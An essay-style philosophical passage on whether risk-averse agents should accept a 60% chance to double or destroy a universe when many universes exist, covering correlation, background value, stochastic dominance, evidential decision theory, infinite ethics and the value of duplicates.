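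He also suggests, without relying on quantum mechanics, that if everyone in similar situations maximized expected value, the results would probably be best overall, even though many individual choices would fail. Ultimately, though, he finds it intuitive that an outcome should matter in proportion to its probability. A risk-averse reader doesn't share that intuition, so for them the case for the red button depends on there really being many independent attempts.

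### When one fact decides every universe's fate

All the calculations so far assume that the universes' results are independent of each other. Tomasik gives an example of a risk that is not independent across universes. Computer scientists don't know whether P = NP, which roughly means that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. The answer is the same in every possible world, so a large number of universes can't average out the risk.

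Suppose the example gamble succeeds only if P and NP are different, and that 60% is the best estimate anyone can make of the probability that they are. A million universes that gamble would then win or lose together, just as they would if the outcome depended on a shared law of nature. There would be a 40% chance that all of them are ruined.

The square-root planner now compares 0.6 × √2,000,000, or about 849, with √1,000,000, or 1,000. The ratio is 0.85 to 1, the same as for a single universe, so the planner refuses. A planner who squares probabilities also refuses, valuing the gamble at 720,000 and the safe option at 1,000,000. Stefánsson likewise finds that if three patients must all gain or all lose together, treating them is worth −0.75, three times as bad as treating one.

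A risk-neutral altruist doesn't mind whether the risk is shared, because the expected total is the same either way. The online discussion *quantum versus logical bombs* imagines humanity spread over ten planets, with a choice between destroying nine for certain and taking a 90% chance of destroying all ten. One planet survives on average in both cases. One participant argued that indifference makes sense only if the value of humanity is proportional to how much of it there is. Someone who cares a great deal that humanity survives somewhere should prefer to lose nine planets for certain. For the same reason, that person should much prefer a million independent example gambles to a million that all have the same outcome.

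Doubts about value can be a shared risk too. Zhao notes that his argument doesn't extend to uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, because the correct theory doesn't change from one choice to the next. If the universes gambled on creating beings whose lives might have no value, and the doubt were about ethics, the gambles would all succeed or all fail.

Tomasik's partial solution is that the inhabitants of different universes might stake their futures on different unsettled questions, so that correct guesses in some universes would make up for mistakes in others. With a million universes and a million unrelated bets, the law of large numbers would apply again. He says how much this helps depends on the size of the stakes and how closely the bets are correlated.

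### Risks that are partly shared

Most real risks are probably a mixture. Stefánsson's example is lifting Covid restrictions in preschools and in high schools. These are separate policies, but if one goes badly, the other is more likely to go badly too.

Statisticians measure such a link with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for results that always match. Suppose each universe's result has variance s² and every pair of universes has correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average, add N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρs², then divide by N². This gives

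s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The second term in the brackets approaches zero as N grows, but the first stays the same. In the example gamble, s² is 0.96. If ρ = 0.25, the standard deviation of the average is 0.98 for one universe, 0.56 for ten, 0.50 for 100 and 0.49 for a million. Universes beyond the first hundred add almost no safety. The average over a million universes at this correlation has about the same variance as the average over four independent ones. Four independent universes were enough for the square-root planner, but the planner who squares probabilities needed more.

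The variance doesn't fully describe the danger, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. For example, there might be a 25% chance that a single fact decides every toss and a 75% chance that all the tosses are independent. A million universes would then have a 10% chance of all being ruined, a 15% chance of all doubling and a 75% chance of an average very close to 1.2. The square-root planner values this gamble at 1.03 per universe, above the 1 for the safe option, and accepts. The planner who squares probabilities values it at 0.99 and refuses.

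A shared fact could also change the odds without determining the result. Suppose all the universes have the same chance of success, which is equally likely to be 84.5% or 35.5%. The correlation is again 0.25. Total ruin is now practically impossible, but there is a 50% chance that the average falls to about 0.71. The square-root planner still accepts, at 1.07, and the other planner still refuses, at 0.96.

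In the first version, however many universes there are, the square-root planner tolerates at most about a 39% chance that one fact decides the outcome in every universe, and the planner who squares probabilities tolerates at most about 24%. A multiverse-wide altruist who wants to persuade cautious people therefore needs to know where the 40% risk comes from, as well as how many universes there are.

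Writers on internet forums have disagreed about this in the case of advanced AI. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that a 20% chance of surviving it doesn't mean that humanity survives in 20% of the branches that start from today. He suspects that our present position already settles the result in nearly all of them, and that we just don't know which result it is. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, doubts that the outcome is so firmly settled and sees no reason to count only branches that start now, since civilizations that parted from ours 200 years ago could have had very different luck. Miller and Turchin, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguish hopes that come true only in some worlds from hopes that come true in all or none. A war over Taiwan might slow AI by cutting the supply of chips, but it would happen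 only in some worlds, whereas if alignment, meaning getting AI to do what people intend, is easy, it is easy for every civilization. Both kinds of uncertainty could be present. To the extent that the danger depends on how hard alignment is, adding universes wouldn't reassure a cautious planner, even if their histories had nothing else in common.

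## How other universes can bear on a choice made in only one

A cautious planner choosing for a million universes would take the gamble in every one, but no such planner exists. The inhabitants of each universe choose only for themselves, and by definition nothing they do affects anyone elsewhere. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) says that most philosophers think long-run arguments fail to show that we should maximize expected value. One reason is that it's unclear why a long run should matter to people who don't face one. The inhabitants of a single universe don't face one, because they stake everything they have on a single gamble.

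Something has to connect a choice made in one universe with the total value across all universes. Value in other universes might make a loss in this one less serious. It might be absurd for the right choice in one universe to depend on whether others exist. Or choosing to gamble might be evidence that people in other universes will gamble too.

### Value that is safe somewhere else

Suppose there is one other universe, whose value is 1 whatever you do. Philosophers call this background value. If you care about the total value of both universes and score it by its square root, gambling gives you a 60% chance of a total of 3 and a 40% chance of a total of 1, for an expected score of 1.439. Playing safe gives a total of 2, for a score of 1.414. So gambling is the better choice, although you would refuse the gamble if your universe were the only one.

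The gamble is the same in both cases, but when there is value in other universes, losing yours no longer means losing everything. The square-root curve is steepest near zero and straightens as total value grows, so the more value is safe elsewhere, the lower the chance of success you need. That chance is 71% when yours is the only universe, 57% with 1 unit elsewhere, 51.1% with 10 units and 50.1% with 100. A risk-neutral person would accept any chance above 50%.

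For this connection to hold, the people in the other universe don't have to gamble, resemble you or even face a choice. However, it makes the right choice depend on facts that seem to have nothing to do with it. Someone who believes that 0.3 units are safe elsewhere should refuse the example gamble, while someone who believes that 0.5 units are safe should accept it. The safe value can also be in our own universe's past, since nothing we do now can affect whatever happiness there was in ancient Egypt.

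Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, treats this as a serious fault. Philosophers had already objected to some views about population because they imply that you would need to study ancient Egypt to know whether to have a child. For example, if the average happiness of everyone who ever lives is what matters, a new life is good or bad depending on how happy the Egyptians were. Wilkinson extends this Egyptology objection to attitudes to risk. He thinks we should accept Background Independence, the principle that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same fixed amount of value to every possible outcome of both.

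The square-root scorer violates this principle. But someone who follows Buchak's theory without curving the values satisfies it, so safe universes give them no reason to gamble, no matter how many there are.

### When the background is uncertain too

Other universes can bear on your choice if they are taking risks of their own. Suppose some of them will take the example gamble whatever you do, each with an independent toss. The table shows how someone who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² values the total.

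| Other universes gambling | If you play safe | If you gamble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.720 | −0.280 |
| 1 | 1.720 | 1.670 | −0.050 |
| 2 | 2.670 | 2.685 | +0.015 |
| 3 | 3.685 | 3.732 | +0.046 |

Two other universes taking the gamble are enough to change whether yours should take it. Playing safe in your universe no longer makes the total across universes safe, and your gamble may succeed when theirs fail.

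Tarsney has a more general result, based on stochastic dominance, that covers nearly every kind of caution. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates, even though it does worse when the coin lands heads. Almost every theory of rational choice, including Buchak's, rules out choosing a dominated option.

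Without any background, the example gamble doesn't dominate playing safe, because playing safe gives a better chance of having at least 1. A background of unknown value can change that. For any level of total value T, gambling has a 60% chance of lifting the total to T or above if playing safe would have left it short by 1 unit or less. It has a 40% chance of dropping the total below T if playing safe would have cleared T by less than 1 unit. So gambling improves your chance of reaching T unless playing safe is at least 1.5 times as likely to narrowly clear T as to narrowly miss it. If gambling improves your chance for every T, it dominates.

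The example gamble dominates if you are uncertain enough about the background value. Suppose your beliefs about that value follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls by a constant proportion with each further unit on either side. For the gamble to dominate, the distribution's scale must be at least 1/ln 1.5, or about 2.47, which corresponds to being 95% sure of the background value to within about 7.4 universes' worth in either direction. Anyone less sure than that who cares about the total and avoids dominated options should gamble, however cautious they are.

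Tarsney's own examples have smaller stakes. In one, an action has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if p is above 25%, and if you are 95% sure of the background to within 500 lives either way, it dominates doing nothing once p is above about 25.2%. For long shots, the gap is proportionally much wider. If the prize is 2,000 lives, the expected value is positive above 0.025%, but the action dominates only above about 0.3%. Tarsney welcomes this, because he wants a theory that requires ordinary good gambles but lets people turn down tiny chances of enormous prizes. A 60% chance of doubling a universe is not a long shot, so under his theory the inhabitants can't refuse it on that ground.

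The result holds only if the probabilities of the background totals fall off no faster than exponentially and there is some chance that the background is extremely bad. A million universes that each end with 0 or 2 don't meet these conditions. Their total can't be less than 0, so playing safe guarantees at least 1 overall and gambling doesn't. The follower of Buchak in the table would still gamble, but someone who cared only about the worst possible total could refuse.

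Dominance requires you to be unsure how many other beings there are and whether their lives are good or bad. Tarsney argues that everyone should be unsure of this. Nobody has found an upper limit on the size of the universe. On one prior that cosmologists have proposed for a finite universe, the probability of a volume V falls only as V to the power −5/3, which is much slower than exponential. He leaves multiverse theories out of the calculation because he considers them more than the argument needs, but he notes that they add to the uncertainty.

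He then proposes that rationality requires only that we avoid dominated options. Sempere (2022) calls that proposal absurd in *Infinite Ethics 101*, but still finds dominance useful as a backup when expected values fail. The case for gambling depends only on the uncontroversial claim that we shouldn't choose dominated options.

### Should ignorance about strangers change your mind?

Tarsney admits that it sounds odd for a life-or-death decision to depend on your uncertainty about beings in distant galaxies whom you can never affect. To make it seem less odd, he imagines that Methuselah is the only sentient being there will ever be. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. Either choice seems reasonable. Then Methuselah gets a box that will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a distribution typically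 many thousands of years wide. Taking the 100 years no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, and the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, so it seems clear that he should gamble.

Utilitarians don't care whose welfare it is, so according to Tarsney, a utilitarian who is unsure how much welfare there is elsewhere is in the same position as Methuselah. But others may think it matters that Methuselah gets the years from the box himself, whereas the inhabitants of a ruined universe get nothing from the other universes. They can accept the conclusion about Methuselah without accepting it for universes.

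Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to reach nearly the opposite verdict. He thinks it is absurd for our ignorance of unaffected events to change what we should do. In his example, you could spend years researching how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. You know in advance that, whatever you found, you would judge the safe option at least as good as the gamble. Yet until you do the research, you have to judge the gamble better. He takes this as a reason to accept gambles on tiny chances of enormous prizes, not as a reason to ignore the background. If we already accepted such gambles, learning more would make no difference.

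The follower of Buchak in the table has this problem on a small scale. They gamble if two other universes are gambling. But if they could find out how those two tosses had gone, they would refuse to gamble whatever the results, because they would then be comparing 0.72 with 1. Nobody can find out what happened in another universe, so the conflict would never come up in practice, but it still suggests that their caution is unstable. A risk-neutral altruist would gamble both before and after learning the results, so they don't have this problem.

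### One god or many

The argument about a god who rules many worlds relies on the claim that, at some point, one more gamble must improve things. For a god who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² and rules eight worlds, the first two gambles make things worse and each of the other six makes them better. A local god who rules only one world, and knows that two others are gambling, therefore does better to gamble too.

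So far, this repeats the argument from background value. It requires the local god to care about the total, be cautious about it in the same way as the universal god, and know what the others are doing. If no one else is gambling, the local god should play safe. With eight cautious local gods, one who gambles alone lowers the value from 8 to 7.72. They can therefore all keep playing safe, even though they all prefer eight gambles, worth 8.063, to eight safe worlds.

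The argument's last step is the principle that the right choice on one world can't depend on worlds it doesn't affect. This is meant to remove the dependence on other gods. A weaker version of the principle is hard to deny: if you add up value, worlds that are the same in two outcomes can't affect which outcome is better. But the argument needs a stronger version about risky options, which doesn't follow from the weaker one. Someone who is cautious about the total cares how a loss here would combine with what happens elsewhere, so we should expect their choice to depend on other worlds.

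Among people who maximize expected utility, the only ones who can always ignore the background are those who are risk-neutral and those with utility curves like that of the planner who counts each unit of value at 60% of the one before. That planner refuses to gamble even when choosing for a million universes, so people with such curves would reject the argument much earlier, at the claim that the universal god should gamble.

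A cautious person therefore can't consistently refuse the gamble when there is only one universe, take it when there are a million, and believe that other universes never matter. That last belief seems the easiest to give up. But then the inhabitants' decision depends on whether the other universes really exist.

### Choosing as evidence

The eight local gods are stuck because each treats the others' choices as fixed. This seems wrong if they all think in exactly the same way, since whatever one decides, the others will decide too. Evidential decision theory takes this correlation into account.

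The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise. If she is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence of what the closed box contains and so takes it alone, while a causal decision theorist takes both because the contents are already fixed and taking both gets $1,000 more whatever they are.

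In his paper on evidential decision theory, Wilkinson treats moral choices in the same way, as evidence of what similar people elsewhere choose. You might object that noticing your desire to gamble already gives you this evidence, so acting on the desire tells you nothing new. Wilkinson replies that the others resemble you both in their desires and in how they respond to them, and you don't know how you respond until you choose.

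Even a weak resemblance between you and the decision-makers in other universes can matter. Suppose there are a million universes, and your choice to gamble raises the probability that each of the others gambles from 50% to 51%. That is about 10,000 more gambles, which on average double the value of about 6,000 universes and destroy about 4,000, for a net gain of 2,000 units. An evidential decision theorist who cares about the total should treat the choice as one between a multiverse with these extra gambles and one without them.

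Wilkinson acknowledges several exceptions when the number of similar choosers is finite. If two options have the same expected value, a cautious person can prefer the safer one however many people face the choice. People whose utility curve has the same shape as the 60% planner's will never change their minds. Some followers of Buchak won't either, if r jumps suddenly near certainty instead of rising smoothly. For any finite number of choosers, someone could be cautious enough to keep refusing.

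The number required can also be larger than it looks. Wilkinson writes that after 1,000 repetitions of his roulette rescue, both the square-root scorer and someone who squares probabilities would prefer the wheel to the certain rescue. This is true of the square-root scorer, who needs only about 350 spins, but by a rough calculation someone who squares probabilities needs about 16,500. That person would value 1,000 spins, which save 1,027 people on average with a standard deviation of about 195, at only about 917, less than the 1,000 people saved by the certain rescues. The error doesn't affect Wilkinson's general result, and the example gamble needs only eight universes because its odds are much better.

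Some people elsewhere might tend to choose the opposite of what you choose. Suppose that people in 30% of a million universes always do so, and people in the rest choose as you do. If you gamble, people in 700,000 universes gamble and the expected total is 1.14 million. If you play safe, people in 300,000 gamble and it is 1.06 million. But if 60% did the opposite, your gambling would be evidence that fewer people gamble, and even a risk-neutral altruist who accepted evidential decision theory should play safe. Wilkinson thinks we should expect people who do the opposite to be in the minority, because the people we know are more often like us than opposite to us, and it would be surprising if our position were unusual.

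Other people's results might also be linked to yours. A version of the law of large numbers still works if the links fade for people farther from you, and that assumption seems reasonable for ordinary luck. This version doesn't help if the gamble depends on a law of nature or a mathematical fact, because those links don't weaken with distance.

### If you reject evidential decision theory

A causal decision theorist can deny that the others' choices matter in this way, because your choice changes only your own universe and doesn't affect what people in other universes do. This blocks Wilkinson's argument, but the other universes still matter as background to your choice. A causal decision theorist who squares probabilities should gamble if they know that two others will gamble anyway. Tarsney's result holds under either decision theory.

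MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that you can have reason to act on evidential decision theory even if you think it is probably false. If you are unsure which decision theory is right, they argue, you should hedge by giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. If you are an altruist, that will often be evidential decision theory, because it also counts the choices of people who resemble you.

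Suppose you square probabilities, think there is a 20% chance that evidential decision theory is right, and believe that the people in a million universes, including yours, will all choose as you do. If evidential decision theory is right, gambling is better by about 199,000 units. If causal decision theory is right and you ignore what the others do, gambling is worse by 0.28 units. Hedging between the two theories clearly favours the gamble. But this assumes that we can measure the stakes under both theories on the same scale, and someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to hedge in this way.

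Wilkinson allows that his result could also be counted against evidential decision theory. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because our preference for the certain rescue over the roulette wheel comes from imagining a single rescue. An evidential decision theorist would say that we aren't making a single choice, and that being cautious about a vast number of rescues doesn't mean turning down the wheel. This won't convince someone who finds it incredible that distant strangers should matter to a rescue at all, but their objection is to evidential decision theory itself and has little to do with risk.

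You could also reject the gamble by holding that what happens far away matters much less, but that would mean giving up multiverse-wide altruism. Or you could accept that gambling is better and still think it wrong. Wilkinson's result is about which option is better, and he says that what we ought to do follows from it only in some cases, such as when we are helping people without breaking any moral constraint. Gambling with the lives of people who have refused is unlikely to be such a case.

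### Infinitely many universes

If there are infinitely many universes, each with a value of 1, the total stays infinite whether one of them disappears or 40% of them do. Someone who considered only the total would have no reason to prefer the gamble, or even to save a universe when they could do so without sacrificing anything.

We also can't assume that what is true of larger and larger finite numbers is true of an infinite one. Wilkinson gives the example of a square whose width you keep doubling and whose height you keep halving. Its area is the same at every stage, but after infinitely many stages you would be left with a line, which has no area.

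His solution, which he calls Expansionism, is to compare outcomes within an ever larger region. One outcome is better than another if the sum of the differences in value eventually becomes and stays positive, wherever the region is centred. The loss of one universe is then bad even if there are infinitely many others, because the sum stays at −1 once the region includes that universe.

Infinitely many safe universes therefore don't make the gamble more attractive. If only your universe gambles, the others are the same in both outcomes and cancel out. You have a 60% chance of making the multiverse one unit better and a 40% chance of making it one unit worse. Expansionism ranks outcomes but doesn't determine how much risk to accept, so a cautious inhabitant can still refuse.

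If infinitely many universes gamble, the sum goes up by 1 for each success and down by 1 for each failure as the region grows to take in more universes. It may fall at first, but it rises more often than it falls. Once it has reached 30, the chance that it will ever fall back to 0 is (2/3)^30, or about 1 in 190,000. With probability 1, it eventually becomes positive and stays positive. So the multiverse in which everyone gambles is certain, in this sense, to be better than the one in which everyone plays safe. Caution then gives no reason to refuse, because there is no longer any risk. If the chance of success were exactly 50%, the sum would keep returning to 0 forever, and Expansionism wouldn't rank either outcome above the other.

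Expansionism may not work for a multiverse because it depends on distances. Infinitely many universes fail and infinitely many succeed, so you could list them with two failures for every success, and the sum would fall without limit. Expansionism avoids this by adding universes in order of their distance from a starting point. That makes sense for remote regions of our own space, and perhaps for bubbles within one inflating space. But if other universes are separate mathematical structures, there are no distances between them to fix the order. Wilkinson's argument was about distant parts of our own universe, and it doesn't obviously extend to such structures.

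Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many choosers, but he argues that the possibility is enough to justify gambling, because gambling is infinitely better if there are and could be only finitely worse if there aren't. He thinks the probability that there are infinitely many should be fairly high, perhaps above 50%, since several leading cosmological theories imply it, but says even 0.1% would be enough.

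You could resist the argument by putting an upper limit on utility or by giving small probabilities no weight. Wilkinson replies that resisting it when the probability is as high as 10% or 50% would take an attitude to risk so extreme that it gave bizarre results in other cases. That is a good reply at 50%. At 0.1%, though, the argument requires letting a small chance of an infinite gain outweigh any finite loss, and many cautious people reject that kind of reasoning. Wilkinson defends it in his paper on fanaticism, so this isn't much of a problem for him.

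### Caring about the difference you make

All these arguments assume that the inhabitants are cautious about the total amount of value, but they might instead be cautious about how much difference they make. Wilkinson touches on this in a footnote about the roulette wheel, citing work by Hilary Greaves and others. He stipulates that everyone who isn't rescued will drown. Without that stipulation, you might save no one because no one needed saving, and it would be unclear what a risk-averse person should do.

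Suppose someone cares about the difference they make and counts a loss twice as heavily as a gain. Playing safe is certain to make no difference, so it scores 0. Gambling has a 60% chance of adding 1 and a 40% chance of taking 1 away, so it scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and they refuse. Other universes don't affect these scores, however many there are and whatever their inhabitants choose, because their contents are the same whether or not this person gambles. Evidential decision theory could make them relevant only if learning that strangers have gambled counted as making a difference to what the strangers did, which would stretch the phrase considerably.

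Many people would probably mind ending their own world much more than they would mind its ending by chance. But this attitude conflicts with wanting things to go well overall. With enough uncertainty about the value that the choice doesn't affect, refusing the gamble lowers the multiverse's chance of reaching any given level of value. If the inhabitants of a million universes all refuse for this reason, the total stays at 1 million, when it would almost certainly have been about 1.2 million had they all accepted. A multiverse-wide altruist wants the total to be as large as possible, so they can't consistently give priority to not having caused harm themselves. Inhabitants who aren't multiverse-wide altruists can, and they will refuse however many other universes there are.

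## How strong the required altruism is

"Altruism" covers several commitments in this argument. A multiverse-wide altruist cares about strangers in unreachable universes as much as about neighbours. They also think that new people can make up for people who die, and that a flourishing universe is worth just as much when there are many others like it. Finally, they add up the value of all the universes and don't count the complete loss of one as an extra evil. Someone could hold any of these views without the others, and the case for the gamble depends on some much more than on others.

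### Strangers out of reach

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. If neither kind of distance matters, it's hard to see why it should matter that no signal could ever travel between us and a stranger, since the stranger's pain is just as bad for them either way.

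But Sidgwick also held that a rational being should aim at the general good only so far as their efforts can attain it, and nothing we do here can bring about good in another universe. So you could agree that people elsewhere matter just as much and still leave them out of your decisions. One respondent to Roko's forum poll *What value extra copies?* (2010) took this position, writing that worlds with no causal connection to them shouldn't influence what they decide. An evidential decision theorist would reply that your choice can still be evidence of what happens in those worlds.

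Other people tie moral concern to relationships. The philosopher David Lewis believed in more universes than almost anyone, because he thought every possible world is as real as ours. Bricker (2014) explains in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* that these worlds differ from ours only in their relation to us, and that we can't reach them through space, time or causation. Yet Lewis thought the evils in them were irrelevant to morality. Nolan (2021) quotes in *What Would Lewis Do?* his remark that an ethics of our own world is probably already "far too universalistic" and "a betrayal of our particular affections". Nolan suspects Lewis meant only to condemn theories entirely about everyone's welfare, which would leave room for some universal concern.

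Lewis also had less reason than a multiverse-wide altruist to think about the total. On his theory, every possible world exists whatever anyone does, so no choice could make the sum of all worlds better or worse. If there are only a million universes and their inhabitants reason alike, the total may well depend on what they choose. His appeal to loyalty still applies then.

A whole community might be loyal in this way too. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen considers whether people may give less weight to later generations because of their special ties to their own generation. He finds some apparent limitations in this idea, but argues that they mostly disappear when a decision concerns the global community as a whole. The inhabitants of a universe could perhaps use a similar argument to defend favouring themselves over other universes when they decide together.

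But favouring your own universe isn't enough to justify refusing the gamble. Suppose you square probabilities, as in the earlier examples, and think that the people of a million other universes will choose as you do. In your own universe, the gamble is worth 0.28 less to you than staying put. In the other universes, it brings an almost certain gain of 0.2 for each unit of weight you give them. You should therefore gamble if they matter to you 1.4 times as much in total as your own universe, or 1.4 millionths as much each. A causal decision theorist who knows that the others will gamble anyway, and so counts them only as background, must give each a weight of about 1 in 800 before the gamble is worth taking. With so many universes, the argument requires far less than equal concern, and the people who can still refuse are mostly those, like Lewis, who give the others no weight.

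### New people for lost ones

Suppose that winning gives a universe a second population, as large and as happy as the first. Let m be how much a new person counts compared with an existing one. Winning is then worth 1 + m, and a gamble with a 60% chance of winning is worth 0.6 + 0.6m. Refusing is worth 1, so the gamble is at least as good only if m is at least 2/3, which means that three new people make up for two who die. In Cowen's game, with its 51% chance of success, m must be at least 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96.

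The more people a gamble could add, the lower m can be for someone to accept it. Someone whose m is only 0.1 would accept a gamble with a 60% chance of adding seven new populations. If m is 0, no number of new people is enough to justify the gamble.

The simplest person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone, which makes zero the natural figure. Not creating people harms nobody, because people who never exist can't miss anything, whereas the people of a lost universe lose everything they have. This matches what many of us think about ordinary cases, for example that a hospital that lets a patient die doesn't make up for it by helping a couple conceive.

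It's hard to turn this thought into a general theory. Roberts (2018), in *Modal Ethics*, argues against two versions. The first says that only actual people have moral status, and the second says that only the people who exist under an act count in evaluating it. The first is odd when applied to the example gamble, because the inhabitants would have to know what they were going to do, and how it would turn out, before they could work out what they ought to do. If they refuse, the new people never exist and don't count, so refusing was right. If they gamble and win, the new people are actual and count in full, so gambling was right.

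Roberts concludes that even people who will never exist matter morally. But this isn't enough to show that m reaches 2/3. Merely possible people could matter without their creation making up for anyone's death. For example, we could have a reason not to create them if their lives would be miserable.

The threshold of 2/3 also assumes that all the value at stake in a universe belongs to people already alive. Much of it may belong to people who will be born later if nothing goes wrong, and anyone who discounts people who don't exist yet must also discount the loss of those future lives. Suppose that existing people have a share e of the universe's value and that everyone else has weight m. Staying put is worth e + m(1 − e), winning adds m, and losing leaves nothing. The gamble is then worth taking if m is at least 2e/(1 + 2e). If half of the value belongs to existing people, the threshold is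 1/2, and if a hundredth does, it is about 0.02. So in a universe with most of its history ahead of it, discounting people who don't exist yet is a weak objection to the gamble, though giving them no weight at all is still a decisive one.

Most people seem to give future people some weight. Kent (2017) writes in *Replication Ethics* that many people think human extinction would be a much greater disaster than the death of 99% of humanity, and that one can argue for this by counting the future lives lost. He cites no survey, but the view is certainly common. It implies that future people matter, at least if they would otherwise have existed, but not that we could make up for losing them by creating different people.

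### Universes that are too much alike

If space is endless, some universes are exact copies of others, and it matters whether the thousandth copy is worth as much as the first. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a cosmos that ends and then repeats exactly. The second run might add as much value as the first, add less, add none, or make the whole worse.

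Schwitzgebel argues that a duplicate universe adds something by describing a goldfish with a thirty-second memory that swims happily around a ring-shaped pool. Every lap is the same but seems new to the fish, and stopping it would harm it, however many laps it had already swum. Schwitzgebel allows that the first lap may be special. But the fish is a single animal that wants to carry on, and a second universe doesn't continue the life of the first. The comparison works better for the people inside a duplicate universe, who want to see what happens next whether or not someone elsewhere has already seen it.

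Wei Dai described a case closer to the gamble in the forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. In it, we all live in a computer simulation that is running as 100 identical copies, and the organization that runs them has almost run out of money. It can keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or take a bet with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. One copy survives on average either way. Dai would keep the one, because extra identical copies don't seem to add much.

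As a commenter pointed out, risk aversion could also explain this choice. Another commenter helped to separate the two explanations by supposing that 50 more copies are safe somewhere else. The commenter now found it reasonable to be indifferent between the sure copy and the bet, but still thought either was better than shutting down all 100 and spending the money on a good time. Someone who thought extra copies were worthless couldn't share that last preference, since 50 would survive anyway.

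Roko's poll asked forum members how long they would dig a trench with a pickaxe to create a copy of themselves that they could never interact with. In a follow-up, *MWI, copies and probability*, Roko reported that respondents overwhelmingly thought such copies had little value. The poll is weak evidence about the value of repetition, because at least one person answered as though the copies could interact. Another said that a copy of themselves they couldn't interact with was no different to them from a copy of someone else, which suggests indifference to distant strangers more than a dislike of duplicates.

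Roko replied with a thought experiment about a grenade with a quantum detonator. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the grenade kills you in one branch and gives you $100 in another. Someone who puts no value on copies should apparently thank whoever threw it. Critics answered that they would object just as much to a grenade governed by ordinary chance, because they don't want to die. Wei Dai thought many people inconsistently believed that copies in other quantum branches matter, that copies far away in space don't, and that we ought to value both kinds alike.

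Copies might add no value if two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) argues that they have two experiences. If they shared one, the pain would be no reason against putting a brain into agony when an exact double somewhere was already in the same state. And if the universe is infinite and every possible brain state occurs in it somewhere, nobody could ever cause any pleasure or pain. These are strong reasons to think that a duplicate's suffering counts, and it would be strange if a duplicate's happiness didn't.

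The gamble could be more attractive if duplicates added no value. Suppose a million universes are identical until their tosses. If all play safe, the multiverse is worth 1. If all gamble, some are virtually certain to win, and the multiverse is worth 2. The 400,000 losses don't reduce this value, because the futures those universes would have had by winning exist elsewhere. Even with only ten universes, the chance that all fail is about 1 in 10,000. This works only if winning brings something new, because a second copy of the same population would leave the multiverse's value at 1.

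Repetition is a more serious problem if the universes differ from one another and each can grow only by repeating itself. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, the value of an experience depends partly on how many similar ones exist. Each near-duplicate adds less value than the last, and their total value approaches a limit. A simplified version scores x units of similar welfare as x/(x + 1), so one unit scores 1/2 and two units score 2/3.

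Suppose we apply that curve to a million universes, each with a kind of life found nowhere else, and that winning gives a universe twice as much of its own kind. If every universe plays safe, the total score is 500,000. If every universe gambles, about 600,000 win and score 2/3 each, and the rest score nothing, so the total is about 400,000. The altruist should now tell them all to refuse. As with new people, the second unit has to be worth at least 2/3 as much as the first to justify the gamble, and on this curve it is worth only a third as much.

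Returns diminish much less steeply in MacAskill's full theory. In replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, he explains that a single identical copy adds almost as much value as the original, because returns diminish noticeably only when near-duplicates become extremely numerous. The gamble would therefore usually be worth taking, but in an infinite universe near-duplicates probably are that numerous. One reader objected that every kind of experience would then already be at its limit, so no local action could add value. Forethought's draft accepts this for the simplest version of the theory and suggests allowing infinitely small improvements.

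People who judge outcomes by adding up welfare can reject the whole theory. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that increasing variety might require making someone's life worse without making anyone else's better. *The Reified Referent*, a forum post, likewise rejects the idea that a change can improve the world if it benefits no one. MacAskill replies that you wouldn't want to spend your own life repeating its single best moment, even if you never got bored. But nobody experiences the variety of a multiverse the way a person experiences the variety in their own life.

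### A penalty for losing everything

Even someone who adds up welfare across universes might think that the end of a universe is worse than the sum of what its people lose. Suppose we subtract a further k units whenever a universe is lost completely. The example gamble is then worth 1.2 − 0.4k, which is more than 1 only if k is less than 0.5. In Cowen's game, k has to be less than about 0.04, so even a small extra penalty would be enough reason to turn the game down.

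An extra penalty for extinction is justified only if extinction destroys something besides present and future lives, such as the worth of a whole history or civilization beyond what its members get from it. The common view that extinction is far worse than the death of 99% of humanity doesn't support a penalty if the reason is that extinction also prevents all future lives. The fall from 1 to 0 already includes those lives, so subtracting more would count them twice.

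Chappell's *Value Holism* explores holist views, on which the value of a world is more than the sum of the lives in it, including one on which adding good lives can make a world worse. A holist could say that each universe is valuable as a whole and that its destruction is a further loss, beyond the losses to its inhabitants. Anyone who agrees with *The Reified Referent* should be suspicious of this further loss, because no individual suffers it.

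A commenter on Wei Dai's post cared little whether there were 50 copies of the universe or one, but a great deal whether there was one or none. Like the wish for humanity to survive somewhere, this preference counts against shared risks, which could destroy every copy together, but hardly at all against independent ones.

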